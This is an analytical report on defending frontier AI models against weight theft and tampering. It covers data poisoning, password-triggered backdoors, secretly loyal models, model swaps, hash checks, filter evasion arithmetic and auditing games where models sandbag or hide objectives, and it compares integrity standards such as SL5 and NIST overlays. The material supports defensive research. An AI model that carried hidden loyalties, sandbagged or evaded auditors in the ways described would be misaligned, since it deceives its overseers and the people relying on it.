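Tampering could sometimes replace theft. Banerjee describes a model that drops all its safeguards for anyone who knows a password. An attacker with the password would get much of the benefit of a stolen copy without moving terabytes of data. But the model would still run on the developer's machines, where staff could read the conversations and close the attacker's account.

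Suppliers give attackers another way to reach both targets. In 2026 outsiders got into Claude Mythos by guessing where it was online, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. This may be another account of the contractor incident in April. The outsiders relied partly on information exposed in a breach at Mercor, an AI training data company, and one of them had access through contract work. The account mentions no tampering. But attackers can also poison training data through its suppliers, so after a breach like Mercor's, investigators need to check whether the intruders altered any data, as well as what they read.

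An attacker who attempts both theft and tampering risks exposing the tampering, because moving the weights out could set off an alarm and lead to an investigation. A patient state might therefore leave the weights where they are to protect its backdoor.

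## Can tampering be detected and undone?

An attacker who tampers with a model without copying its weights out doesn't set off alarms on outgoing data, so the developer has to check the model's files, its training data, or its behavior. Checking the files is easiest and gives a definite answer, but only about whether the files have changed.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one parameter in a trillion-parameter model gives a completely different one. With modern methods, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. So a developer can record a checkpoint's hash when testing ends and recalculate it months later from the file on its servers. If the two hashes match, the developer can be confident that nobody has altered the file.

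Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the models that serve customers with their reference hashes, which would expose a model swap. Ideally, the comparison would use a channel enforced by hardware, because otherwise an attacker who controls the server could report the expected hash while running a different model. The developer also has to protect the reference hashes, for example by signing them with a key that the attacker doesn't have. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, which an attacker could replace with one that contains a backdoor's trigger.

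A hash check, like stocktaking at a nuclear plant, compares what is there with a record of what should be there, but it can't show whether the weights have been copied.

Hashes are much less useful during training. Each training step adjusts nearly all of the weights, so the hash changes whether or not anyone has tampered with them. The developer can hash each checkpoint when saving it and check the hash before resuming, but this detects only tampering that happens while the file is in storage.

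To verify the training itself, someone would have to repeat it from the same starting point with the same data and check whether it produces the same weights. But chips often add numbers in a different order each time, which causes tiny rounding differences. These hardly affect the model, but they completely change the hash, so comparing hashes can't show that two files are almost the same. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research into training runs that auditors can reproduce exactly. They would also like developers to save a snapshot at every step, but they expect storage to be a serious problem. For a hypothetical 2-terabyte model with 100,000 training steps, the weights alone would take 200,000 terabytes.

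Even an exact repeat of training would prove only that the recorded data and code produce the recorded weights. If the data is poisoned, the repeat reproduces the backdoor too. Similarly, if someone poisoned a finished model before the developer recorded its reference hash, every later check will confirm that the poisoned model is unchanged.

### How much poison gets past a good filter

Banerjee and Aarne use some simple arithmetic to show how accurate a data filter would have to be. They start with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and assume that the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. One document in 1,000 then gets through, so the attacker has to submit

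250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents.

At 1,150 tokens each, these 250,000 documents contain about 287 million tokens, or about 420 million at the longer average length used in the experiments. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. The 287 million poisoned tokens would then make up about 0.0003% of the training data before filtering. If the filter caught only 99% of the poisoned documents, 25,000 would be enough.

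A filter that stopped 99.9% of poisoned text would be very good. The open filters that Graf and colleagues tested stopped about 94.5% of the planted comments that reached them, although they were not designed to find poison.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still work on a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiments. That figure is also for a very simple backdoor. If a more complicated behaviour took 10,000 documents, the attacker would have to submit 10 million. The calculation also assumes that each document has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who knows how the filter works could get a much larger share through, but the filter might catch all 250,000 documents if they were near-copies of the same text.

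So many attempts might also expose the attacker. The filter would catch about 249,750 poisoned documents, and staff who noticed how many were similar could block their source and search for the ones that got through.

Whether the developer would notice the attack depends on the filter's false alarm rate, which Banerjee and Aarne set at zero to keep the calculation simple. At the same average length, 100 trillion tokens is about 87 billion documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 870 million false alarms, and only about one flagged document in 3,500 would be poisoned. The developer would also lose a lot of good training data. If the filter wrongly flagged only one clean document in a million, it would produce about 87,000 false alarms, and most of the flagged documents would be poisoned, so the developer would be more likely to notice the attack.

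Developers can also test the filter for tampering by planting samples known to be malicious, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. If a developer plants 1,000 samples, a filter that catches 99.9% of malicious samples should miss about one, so 50 misses would be a clear warning. The test wouldn't reveal an attacker who had changed the filter to let through only their own poison.

### Looking for one loyalty in the data and in the model

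Lamerton and Roger tried both data monitoring and audits on the models they had trained to favour a particular politician. They also trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. Training for each version included about 48,000 exposures to poisoned conversations, so only the amount of clean data changed.

| Poisoned share of the training data | How often the loyalty appeared when it should | Poisoned conversations among those rated most concerning |
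|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

For the last column, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated 100 random conversations from each dataset on how concerning each conversation would be as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Lamerton and Roger's conclusion that this kind of monitoring reliably identifies poisoned samples is too strong for such small numbers. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average, so the top rating probably missed at least half of them. But they are right that finding a single poisoned sample is enough to start an investigation.

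The experiment also made monitoring easy, because the poisoned conversations were numerous and openly encouraged extreme political acts. When 3.125% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation. If only 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, the monitor would have to sample about 13 million to have the same chance. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler poison might evade monitoring altogether.

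Auditing the finished models was much harder. Lamerton and Roger used black-box methods and varied how much the auditor knew. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the beginning of its answer or private notes, and had it continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation. They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model.

Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty found nothing. Telling them what activated the loyalty left the detection rate at 0% for every model. When they knew the politician's name but not what activated the loyalty, the question-and-prompt methods worked in 3% to 6% of attempts on the three main models, and in less than 1% on the diluted versions.

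When the auditors knew both, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of these conversations before any loyalty training. An auditor would therefore need to compare the suspect model with a clean one, or compare its answers about one politician with its answers about others.

These results weaken an argument in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. According to the post, secret loyalties should be easier to find than other hidden goals because few people are likely to be the principal, so auditors could test for loyalty to each of them. The post estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, plus up to 2,000 more if all technical insiders at AI companies are included. But in Lamerton and Roger's audits, knowing the principal's name was far from enough to find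 the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger think that testing every combination of name and activating condition would be prohibitively expensive, but the cost depends on how long the lists are. With 25 names, 40 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations per pair, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations, which a large developer could probably afford. With 2,000 names, the auditor would need 1.6 million. It is harder to make sure that the 40 conditions include the right one.

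### What auditors find when they don't know the answer

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team plants hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of the four auditing teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover such an objective, but asking the model directly never did under realistic conditions.

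A hidden objective of this kind can give auditors plenty of clues, unlike a well-made backdoor, which gives almost none. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a later game in which the model's hidden motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder problem. Sandbagging means that a model hides how capable it is. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

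The auditors, a group of three or four people, could examine the models' internal workings and compare them with a weaker model that they knew to be honest. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Guessing would have done better on average. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result shows how easily an attacker can create false suspects.

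Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many different pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. The type of training mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and then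 been penalised in training for confessing.

Tools that examine the model's internal workings did worse than the best black-box tools. This does not necessarily contradict Banerjee and Aarne's claim that examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that black-box tests miss. Most of the behaviours in AuditBench appeared in ordinary conversations or on particular topics, so questions could bring them out. The agent also struggled to interpret the internal evidence. For example, one tool identified features connected with competitive programming, but the agent did not work out that the model was faking solutions to programming tests.

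One AuditBench behaviour was closer to a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by asking questions. But when it had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations. Lamerton and Roger tried a simpler version of this technique on their loyal models, and it found nothing unless the auditor already knew the politician's name.

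### Searching for the trigger

If a backdoor has a fixed trigger, auditors can search for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that gets a model to repeat training examples it has memorised and looks for recurring text. On backdoors that always produce the same output, the method detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the real false alarm rate could be as high as 20%. It was less reliable on models that wrote insecure code, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

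*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weights without running the model. The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, but for none of the 16 backdoors designed to evade it.

That result matters most for model swaps, because the attacker can test the replacement model against every published detector before swapping it in. Detectors may work better against an attacker who poisons web pages.

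Many auditors will also have less to work with than the developer. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing detectors when the auditor has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Some of these models had unusual results on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak in general. Careless poisoning can therefore have side effects that a developer might notice without finding the trigger.

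### What a developer can undo

A developer can't recall a stolen copy, but it can withdraw a tampered model and train a clean one, provided it knows when the tampering began.

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and an attacker starts adding poisoned data on day 60. If the developer knows when the attack began and has a trusted checkpoint from day 59, it has to repeat 41 days of training. If it knows only that the attack began after day 20, it has to repeat 80 days. If it can't date the attack, it has to restart the whole run, and restarting won't help if the poisoned data is still in the dataset.

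Finding the poison should be easier once the developer knows what the model does wrong. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more manageable than filtering for every possible kind of poison. The search might still fail against an attack like Phantom Transfer, which got past a filter built specifically to find it.

Developers may sometimes be able to remove the behaviour without finding its source. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of both sandbagging models by training them on a single correct answer from the test in question. A developer could do this to every model without knowing which ones were sandbagging. But examples from other tests didn't work, and a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't easily write an example of the right response to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, although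 more specialised training has improved removal in some models without knowledge of the trigger.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that catching the attacker also makes the next model safer. For example, the company can dismiss an employee who planted a secret loyalty and then retrain the model with much more confidence. The post concedes that foreign intelligence services are harder to get rid of, because they may still have access to the company's network.

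Withdrawing a model leaves its earlier output in use. In Banerjee and Aarne's poisoned coding agent scenario, the developer discovers the backdoor nine months after release. By then the agent has written nearly all new American code, and companies and the government have to rebuild years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe. The scenario is probably too pessimistic, since they could start with their most important systems and have people and other models review the code. The review would still cost far more than retraining the model, and the cost would grow each month the backdoor went unnoticed.

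Tampering may also affect later models, because developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors in this way, and recommend recording which model produced each piece of training data. With that record, the developer could at least find and remove everything the compromised model wrote. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a worse possibility, in which AI systems do nearly all AI research and a secretly loyal model tampers with the development of future models. The last trustworthy checkpoint might then be several generations old.

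Tampering is hardest to undo in open-weight models. A developer that finds a backdoor in one can publish a warning and a clean replacement, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

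## Which controls stop theft, which stop tampering, and where do they conflict?

In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a US research organisation, wrote rules to keep secrets from leaking. Their colleague Kenneth Biba then worked out rules against malicious changes and found that they had to be the reverse of the secrecy rules. His result helps explain why many controls that stop theft do nothing to stop tampering.

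### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

The Bell-LaPadula model gives each person a clearance and each file a secrecy level. Programs have clearances too. If C is the person's clearance and S is the file's secrecy level, the person may

read the file only if S ≤ C, and write to it only if S ≥ C.

The first rule is an ordinary clearance requirement. The second stops someone with a high clearance, or a malicious program running under their name, from copying a secret into a public file. Under both rules, information can move only to files at least as secret as the ones it came from.

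In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Biba added a separate integrity level, which for a file depends on how much damage a malicious change could do. If P is the person's integrity level and I is the file's, the person may

read the file only if I ≥ P, and write to it only if I ≤ P.

In Biba's model, the write rule keeps untrusted people from changing important files, and the read rule keeps trusted people from picking up corrupted data or software and passing it on. Biba's example was a database of transport routes that many harmless programs use but that military planners depend on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but almost nobody should be able to change it, which no single secrecy level can achieve.

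David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a third model in 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier work had favoured confidentiality to suit the defence establishment and neglected the integrity that businesses needed. Under the Clark-Wilson model, as in good bookkeeping, staff may change important data only through approved procedures, such as a bank program that always debits one account by the amount it credits to another. It also requires separation of duties, so that no one can complete a sensitive task alone, and an audit trail that records what everyone did.

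To compare the three, imagine a contractor with the lowest clearance and integrity levels and an engineer with the highest. The company's weights also have the highest levels, and a public website has the lowest.

| Action | Bell-LaPadula | Biba | Clark-Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor reads the weights | Blocks it | Allows it | Has no rule |
| The contractor overwrites the weights | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
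| The engineer posts the weights on the website | Blocks it | Allows it | Has no rule |
| The engineer overwrites the weights alone | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it |

Bell-LaPadula lets the contractor overwrite the company's most secret file because doing so leaks nothing. Biba mentioned a stricter version that lets people write only at their own level. That would stop the contractor but not the engineer, whose level matches the file's. Only Clark-Wilson stops the engineer, by requiring an approved release procedure and a second person.

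A developer can apply the secrecy and integrity rules together, but needs a separate label for each. If the same number served as both secrecy level and integrity level, people could read only files at their own level. Ray (2018), in course slides for Colorado State University, points out that no information could then flow between levels, and recommends independent labels. Karger, Austel and Toll (2000), in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity*, proposed a combined policy meant to fix many of the drawbacks people had found in Biba's model.

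Biba wanted separate labels for files but saw little point in rating people separately for leaking and for sabotage, because "human behavior cannot be so neatly divided". He thought that someone who could keep a secret was unlikely to make malicious changes. That's a reasonable assumption about most employees, so one vetting programme can serve both purposes. It's less convincing for executives, who have much stronger reasons to tamper than to steal.

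### Why training on web data breaks Biba's strictest rule

Biba proved that under his rules, integrity can never rise as information passes from file to file. A person who reads file 1 and then writes to file 2 must satisfy

I₂ ≤ P ≤ I₁,

so file 2 can't have a higher integrity level than file 1. The same holds for every further step.

A web page that anyone can edit belongs at the lowest level. A training program that reads the page must also be at the lowest level, and so must every checkpoint the program writes. A developer who followed the strict rule would therefore have to stop training on web pages or treat the finished model as no more trustworthy than the web. The first option would end pre-training as developers now do it. The second fits what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which means monitoring a deployed model and blocking its suspicious actions, because AI control assumes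 that someone may have compromised the model.

Biba also offered looser rules, one of which lets a trusted program read anything as long as it checks what it reads. Clark-Wilson similarly requires an approved procedure to either turn unchecked input into valid data or reject it. AI developers do roughly this with their data filters, so a lot depends on how good the filters are.

Another of Biba's policies gives each file a "corruption level" that falls to the level of the least trusted information that could have gone into it. He warned that this gives no protection and only reports corruption afterwards. It could still help an AI developer see which checkpoints had learned from a website that turned out to be hostile.

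### What each control does

The best-known controls against theft come from RAND's work on model weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the integrity controls below. Several also appear in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry group's guide.

| Control | Effect on weight theft | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of large weights, so staff have time to respond | Do nothing about poison coming in |
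| Encrypted computing | Hides the weights from an intruder who controls the server | Can confirm which code and weights a machine loaded, but processes poisoned data like any other |
| Vetting | Makes it less likely that an employee is a thief | Makes it less likely that an employee will tamper, but has no effect on outsiders who poison web pages |
| Two-person approval | Helps if it covers requests to read or copy weights | Helps if it covers changes to data, code and checkpoints |
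| Write-once storage | Does nothing, because a thief only needs to read | Keeps anyone from altering stored files, but also preserves any poison already in them |
| Signed checkpoints | Do nothing | Expose a swapped file if someone checks the signature |
| Data provenance records | Do nothing | Help staff trace poison to its source |
| Reproducible training | Adds some risk, because anyone who repeats the run ends up with the weights | Would show whether the recorded data and code produced the weights |
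| Tamper-proof logs | Record who copied the weights | Record who changed what |

A manager who sees two-person approval on a list of controls could wrongly assume that it protects against both theft and tampering. A company might require a second employee's consent to copy the weights but let any engineer edit a training dataset alone. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve model releases and changes to datasets and filters. They also want someone to independently verify that the released model matches the approved checkpoint, and a log of who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave.

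Engineers can still change a dataset kept in write-once storage by saving a new version, and the old one stays available for comparison. An attacker then has to get a new version approved or change the setting that determines which version the training program loads.

To sign a checkpoint, the developer calculates its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signature before each later stage of training. Different teams usually handle the stages, and between stages the model sits in storage, where the coalition considers insider attacks common. A signature proves only that someone with the key signed the file, so a signed backdoored model would look more trustworthy than it should.

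The guide's provenance record would list each data source with its version, origin, hash and token count, along with every processing step. It would also include the mixture, meaning how often training draws on each source. The guide's example is 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider who knew that the forums contained poisoned text could raise the forums' share from 5% to 15%, which would about triple the model's exposure to that text. Every document's hash would still match because the documents themselves would be unchanged. The guide therefore recommends recording the mixture cryptographically as well.

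These records are only as reliable as the information that goes into them. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to check data from outside suppliers more closely, and call for research into ways for suppliers to prove that nobody has altered their data.

### A megabyte in and terabytes out

The difference in size between weights and poison explains why limits on outgoing data protect against only one of the two attacks. At 1,150 tokens each and four bytes per token, the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor come to

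250 × 1,150 × 4 = 1.15 million bytes,

or a little over a megabyte. The table compares this with the trillion-parameter model used earlier, on a connection limited to 10 megabits a second.

| What moves | Direction | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | In | 1.15 megabytes | About 1 second |
| 250,000 poisoned documents, enough to get 250 past a filter that catches 99.9% | In | 1.15 gigabytes | 15 minutes |
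| A training set of 10 trillion tokens | In | 40 terabytes | About a year |
| The weights | Out | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |

The weights are about 1.7 million times larger than the poisoned data. A cap on outgoing data works against theft because few legitimate transfers out of the company are nearly as large as the weights. A cap on incoming data wouldn't stop poisoning in the same way. The legitimate training set is about 35 million times larger than the poisoned data, so any limit that let the training set in would let the poisoned data in too.

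Monitoring incoming transfers could help against one kind of tampering. An outsider who trained a replacement model elsewhere would have to bring in 2 terabytes to swap it for the real one, and staff might notice a file that large. But the outsider could instead send a much smaller file of adjustments and apply them to the weights inside the network. An insider could train the replacement on the company's own machines, which would require no incoming transfer.

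### Two engineers with opposite rights

Suppose one engineer at a developer, Ana, can edit post-training data but can't read the weights, and another, Ben, can read the weights but can't change anything.

Ana adds a few hundred poisoned conversations to a dataset. She never opens the weights or copies anything out, so limits on outgoing data, encryption and the approval system for reading weights can all work as intended without stopping her. The training program then uses the dataset to update the weights, so she can influence them without permission to write to the file.

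According to *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, a person can't leak a secret without reading it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Limiting what Ana can read therefore does little to prevent tampering. Biba's proof implies that a model can't be more trustworthy than the data that shaped it, so post-training data needs as high an integrity level as the weights, even if it's much less secret. A developer that protects files only according to their secrecy will probably protect this data too little.

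The control most likely to stop Ana is a second person who reviews her edits. But the reviewer has to recognise the poison, and some poison looks harmless even to someone who knows what to look for. Write-once storage doesn't stop her, because adding data is her job. If the developer later discovers the backdoor, the logs and provenance records could show that she added the conversations, and knowing this might deter her.

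If Ben copies the weights onto a drive, the originals don't change, so the integrity checks find nothing wrong. His copy is exact, so it has the right hash too. The signature might even help him sell it, because a buyer with the company's public verification key could confirm that the file was genuine. The company could make that confirmation harder by keeping its signatures and verification keys on internal systems. To stop him taking the file, it would need limits on outgoing data, searches for unauthorised drives, or a way for him to run the model without reading the weights.

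The company is still right to divide these permissions. An engineer with both could test the poison on a private copy of the model before planting it. Ana would have to guess how well it worked or persuade Ben to help her.

### Where protecting one thing exposes another

To reduce the risk of theft, a developer should keep few copies of the weights. But it also needs old checkpoints to compare when investigating tampering, and a clean one to restore. Banerjee and Aarne would like a snapshot saved at every training step, but even with unlimited storage this would increase the risk of theft, because every late checkpoint is another file worth stealing.

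Hashes solve part of this, because a developer can safely give copies of a hash to several teams or to an outside auditor. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. But a hash can't restore a damaged model, so the developer also needs at least one clean copy of the weights, preferably encrypted and offline, with the key held by someone else. If that copy is on a write-once drive, staff can't erase it when they no longer need it, so they have to destroy the drive or the encryption key, or keep guarding the copy.

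Spare copies of training data are less of a problem, because only the copies of private post-training data need much protection from theft. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping spare copies in several distant locations, so that one accident or attack can't corrupt them all.

**Auditors.** Banerjee and Aarne recommend examining the model's internal workings at every checkpoint. Auditors usually need access to the weights to do this, and anyone with that access could steal them. The developer could run the auditors' tools inside a protected system that releases only short results. This would keep the weights inside the system, but it might prevent auditors from investigating anything odd they hadn't planned for.

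**Secret filters.** Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret so that attackers can't design poisoned data to get past them. This secrecy protects the model's integrity, but it also means that outsiders can't check whether the filters work well and fewer employees can tell if someone has weakened them.

A developer could let auditors submit samples without showing them the filter's code. But an attacker with the same access could keep trying until something passed. If a filter catches 99.9% of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance, the probability that at least one of 3,000 gets through is

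1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The attacker could then write more documents like the successful one. Auditors probably need enough attempts to measure the filter, but the developer should limit and log those attempts.

**Compartments.** Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing work on the filters between teams, with one looking for spam, for example, and another for hidden messages, so that an insider would know only part of the system. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse by slowing the work, and that it gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

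Restricting access also leaves fewer people who might notice something wrong. If 30 employees can see a change and each has an independent 5% chance of finding it suspicious, there is a 79% chance that at least one does. With four employees, the chance falls to 19%.

A developer can avoid some of this loss by sharing records of changes more widely than the files. Staff who can't read the weights or the filter code could still see that someone replaced 900 examples in a dataset on a Sunday night and ask why, though they wouldn't catch poison in an edit that everyone expected.

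### What the controls cost in research speed

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many integrity controls impose "significant productivity taxes" that keep companies from adopting them, but they don't estimate how large these are. The lost productivity probably depends more on how long researchers wait than on how many hours reviewers work. Ten two-day experiments, each depending on the result of the last, take 20 days. If every experiment also waits a day for someone to approve its dataset, the series takes 30.

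Strict controls against theft may delay safety researchers more than others, because safety researchers often need to examine the newest models closely or retrain them in unusual ways. The controls could therefore slow research into detecting tampering.

A developer could reduce the delay by applying the strictest integrity controls only to models it intends to release or use for important internal work. Researchers could then change data freely in experiments, as long as none of the resulting data, code or checkpoints entered a release without passing the full checks. This wouldn't reduce the burden of the controls against theft, since an experimental copy of a leading model is as useful to a thief as the released one.

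## What do current standards, company policies and laws demand against each?

Developers pay for controls against tampering, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, gives an example in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A foreign state might plant a backdoor for use in a war, which wouldn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't also risks falling behind them. Whether developers adopt these controls will therefore depend partly on what standards, policies and laws require.

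Most current documents that mention tampering only require developers to prevent unauthorised changes to their models, without specifying which attackers they have to stop. A company might be able to comply with such a rule using passwords and an access log. If the rule instead required the company to defeat an engineer who can edit training data and has help from a foreign intelligence service, an inspector could check the company's plan against that attacker, and passwords would obviously fail.

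### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The most demanding document is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the cross-industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. It describes what a developer would have to build to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

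The draft describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Thiergart and colleagues expect such states to want advanced AI for themselves or to keep rivals from having it, which gives them a reason to tamper as well as steal. The assets to protect include the most capable models, the research behind them, and the data that goes into them, because an attacker could poison that data. The draft aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together.

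Its defence against theft is much stronger than its defence against poisoned data. The weights would sit in isolated "weight enclaves", and hardware would limit how fast data can leave. Anything too large for the connection would travel on encrypted drives.

Data from outside would first go to a staging area, physically separate from the developer's internal systems, where software would screen it for poison. Suspicious data would stay in quarantine. The developer would also record which version of the software had screened each piece of data, so that it could rescan the data when the software improved. Rescanning could expose poison missed the first time, although a model might already have trained on it.

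Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that this screening would stop the attacker they describe. They write that the "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and leave open whether reliable detection is possible. So for data poisoning, the draft describes an attacker that its own controls can't stop. A nuclear regulator would have good reason to reject a security plan with this gap. Describing the attacker is still useful because it makes the gap clear and gives researchers a goal.

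The detailed rules also require human review only for data that the software flags or can't process, and reviewers may check just a sample of it. Poisoned data that the software misses could therefore reach a training run without anyone reading it. The draft's summary says all outside data should get both automatic screening and human review, so a later version may close this gap.

Only tested and signed code could run in the weight enclaves, and nobody could program there interactively. Two authorised people would have to be present in the secure areas at all times. These rules should make it much harder for insiders to alter training code or swap a checkpoint than to tamper in other ways.

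The draft is less clear about an engineer who edits post-training data. The staging area is for data from outside the company, and each company would decide which actions need two people's approval, though the draft emphasizes operations that involve the models or their encryption keys. It also bases staff vetting on access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure, so someone who can change the data but can't read the weights might face lighter checks.

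The draft has no specific control for comparing stored checkpoints with reference hashes, or for auditing finished models for hidden behaviour. This is only weak evidence that the task force will leave such controls out, because developers can add hash checks fairly quickly and, according to the draft, SL5 will need many controls beyond those with long lead times.

One part of the draft does resemble the nuclear division between theft and sabotage. The draft bases its building requirements on the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secrets. Which rules apply depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, AI systems that act on their own and the theft of research ideas. But Thiergart and colleagues don't list the rules for each case. They also group the theft of ideas with sabotage, so the choice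 is between a narrow set of threats and a broader one rather than between theft and sabotage.

### Other plans from security researchers

RAND's follow-up study on algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, shows how defending against the same attackers can require a second set of security levels. These techniques are valuable because they save computing power. RAND reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned the latest techniques could skip years of research.

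RAND kept its five classes of attacker but identified 44 ways to obtain these ideas and defined five new levels of protection. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. The new levels therefore rely on dividing up knowledge so that few people know everything. At the highest levels, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Participating experts thought that human weaknesses, such as staff talking too freely, were highly feasible routes for every class of attacker.

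A developer can choose different levels for different assets. In RAND's example, a company aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. As with weights, RAND leaves the choice of level to others. The new levels don't cover how to resist someone who wants to change a model.

Nevo's proposal has the broader aim of protecting AI from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". He wants the US government to lead a programme that would make SL5 possible, including government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The programme would defend against the most capable states. But the proposal takes its list of attacks from RAND's study of weight theft, which left out data poisoning, and it includes no checks on training data.

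A few of Nevo's measures would still help against tampering. He wants every interface to the weights to prevent one person from changing them alone, and intelligence agencies to warn developers about plans to modify or sabotage AI systems. He also proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, sometimes with an insider's login. These exercises could test integrity if the organisers asked the attackers to alter a dataset as well as steal a file. For staff screening, he suggests changes to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

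### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The SL5 Standard is an overlay on the same catalogue. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), the project's web page, the series will cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, and include a volume for AI developers. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project because an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The latest overlay document on the page was still an outline from January.

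That outline, from NIST (2026), covers uses of predictive AI such as forecasting machine breakdowns and screening job applicants. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The volume for developers was due later in the series. NIST (2025) had also suggested linking its controls to draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models.

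The outline lists controls against both kinds of attack. One prevents data from leaving. Others check the integrity of software and information, record where components came from, restrict who can make changes, and limit inputs to trusted sources. NIST chose the controls by matching each attack in a catalogue of attacks on AI to suitable defences.

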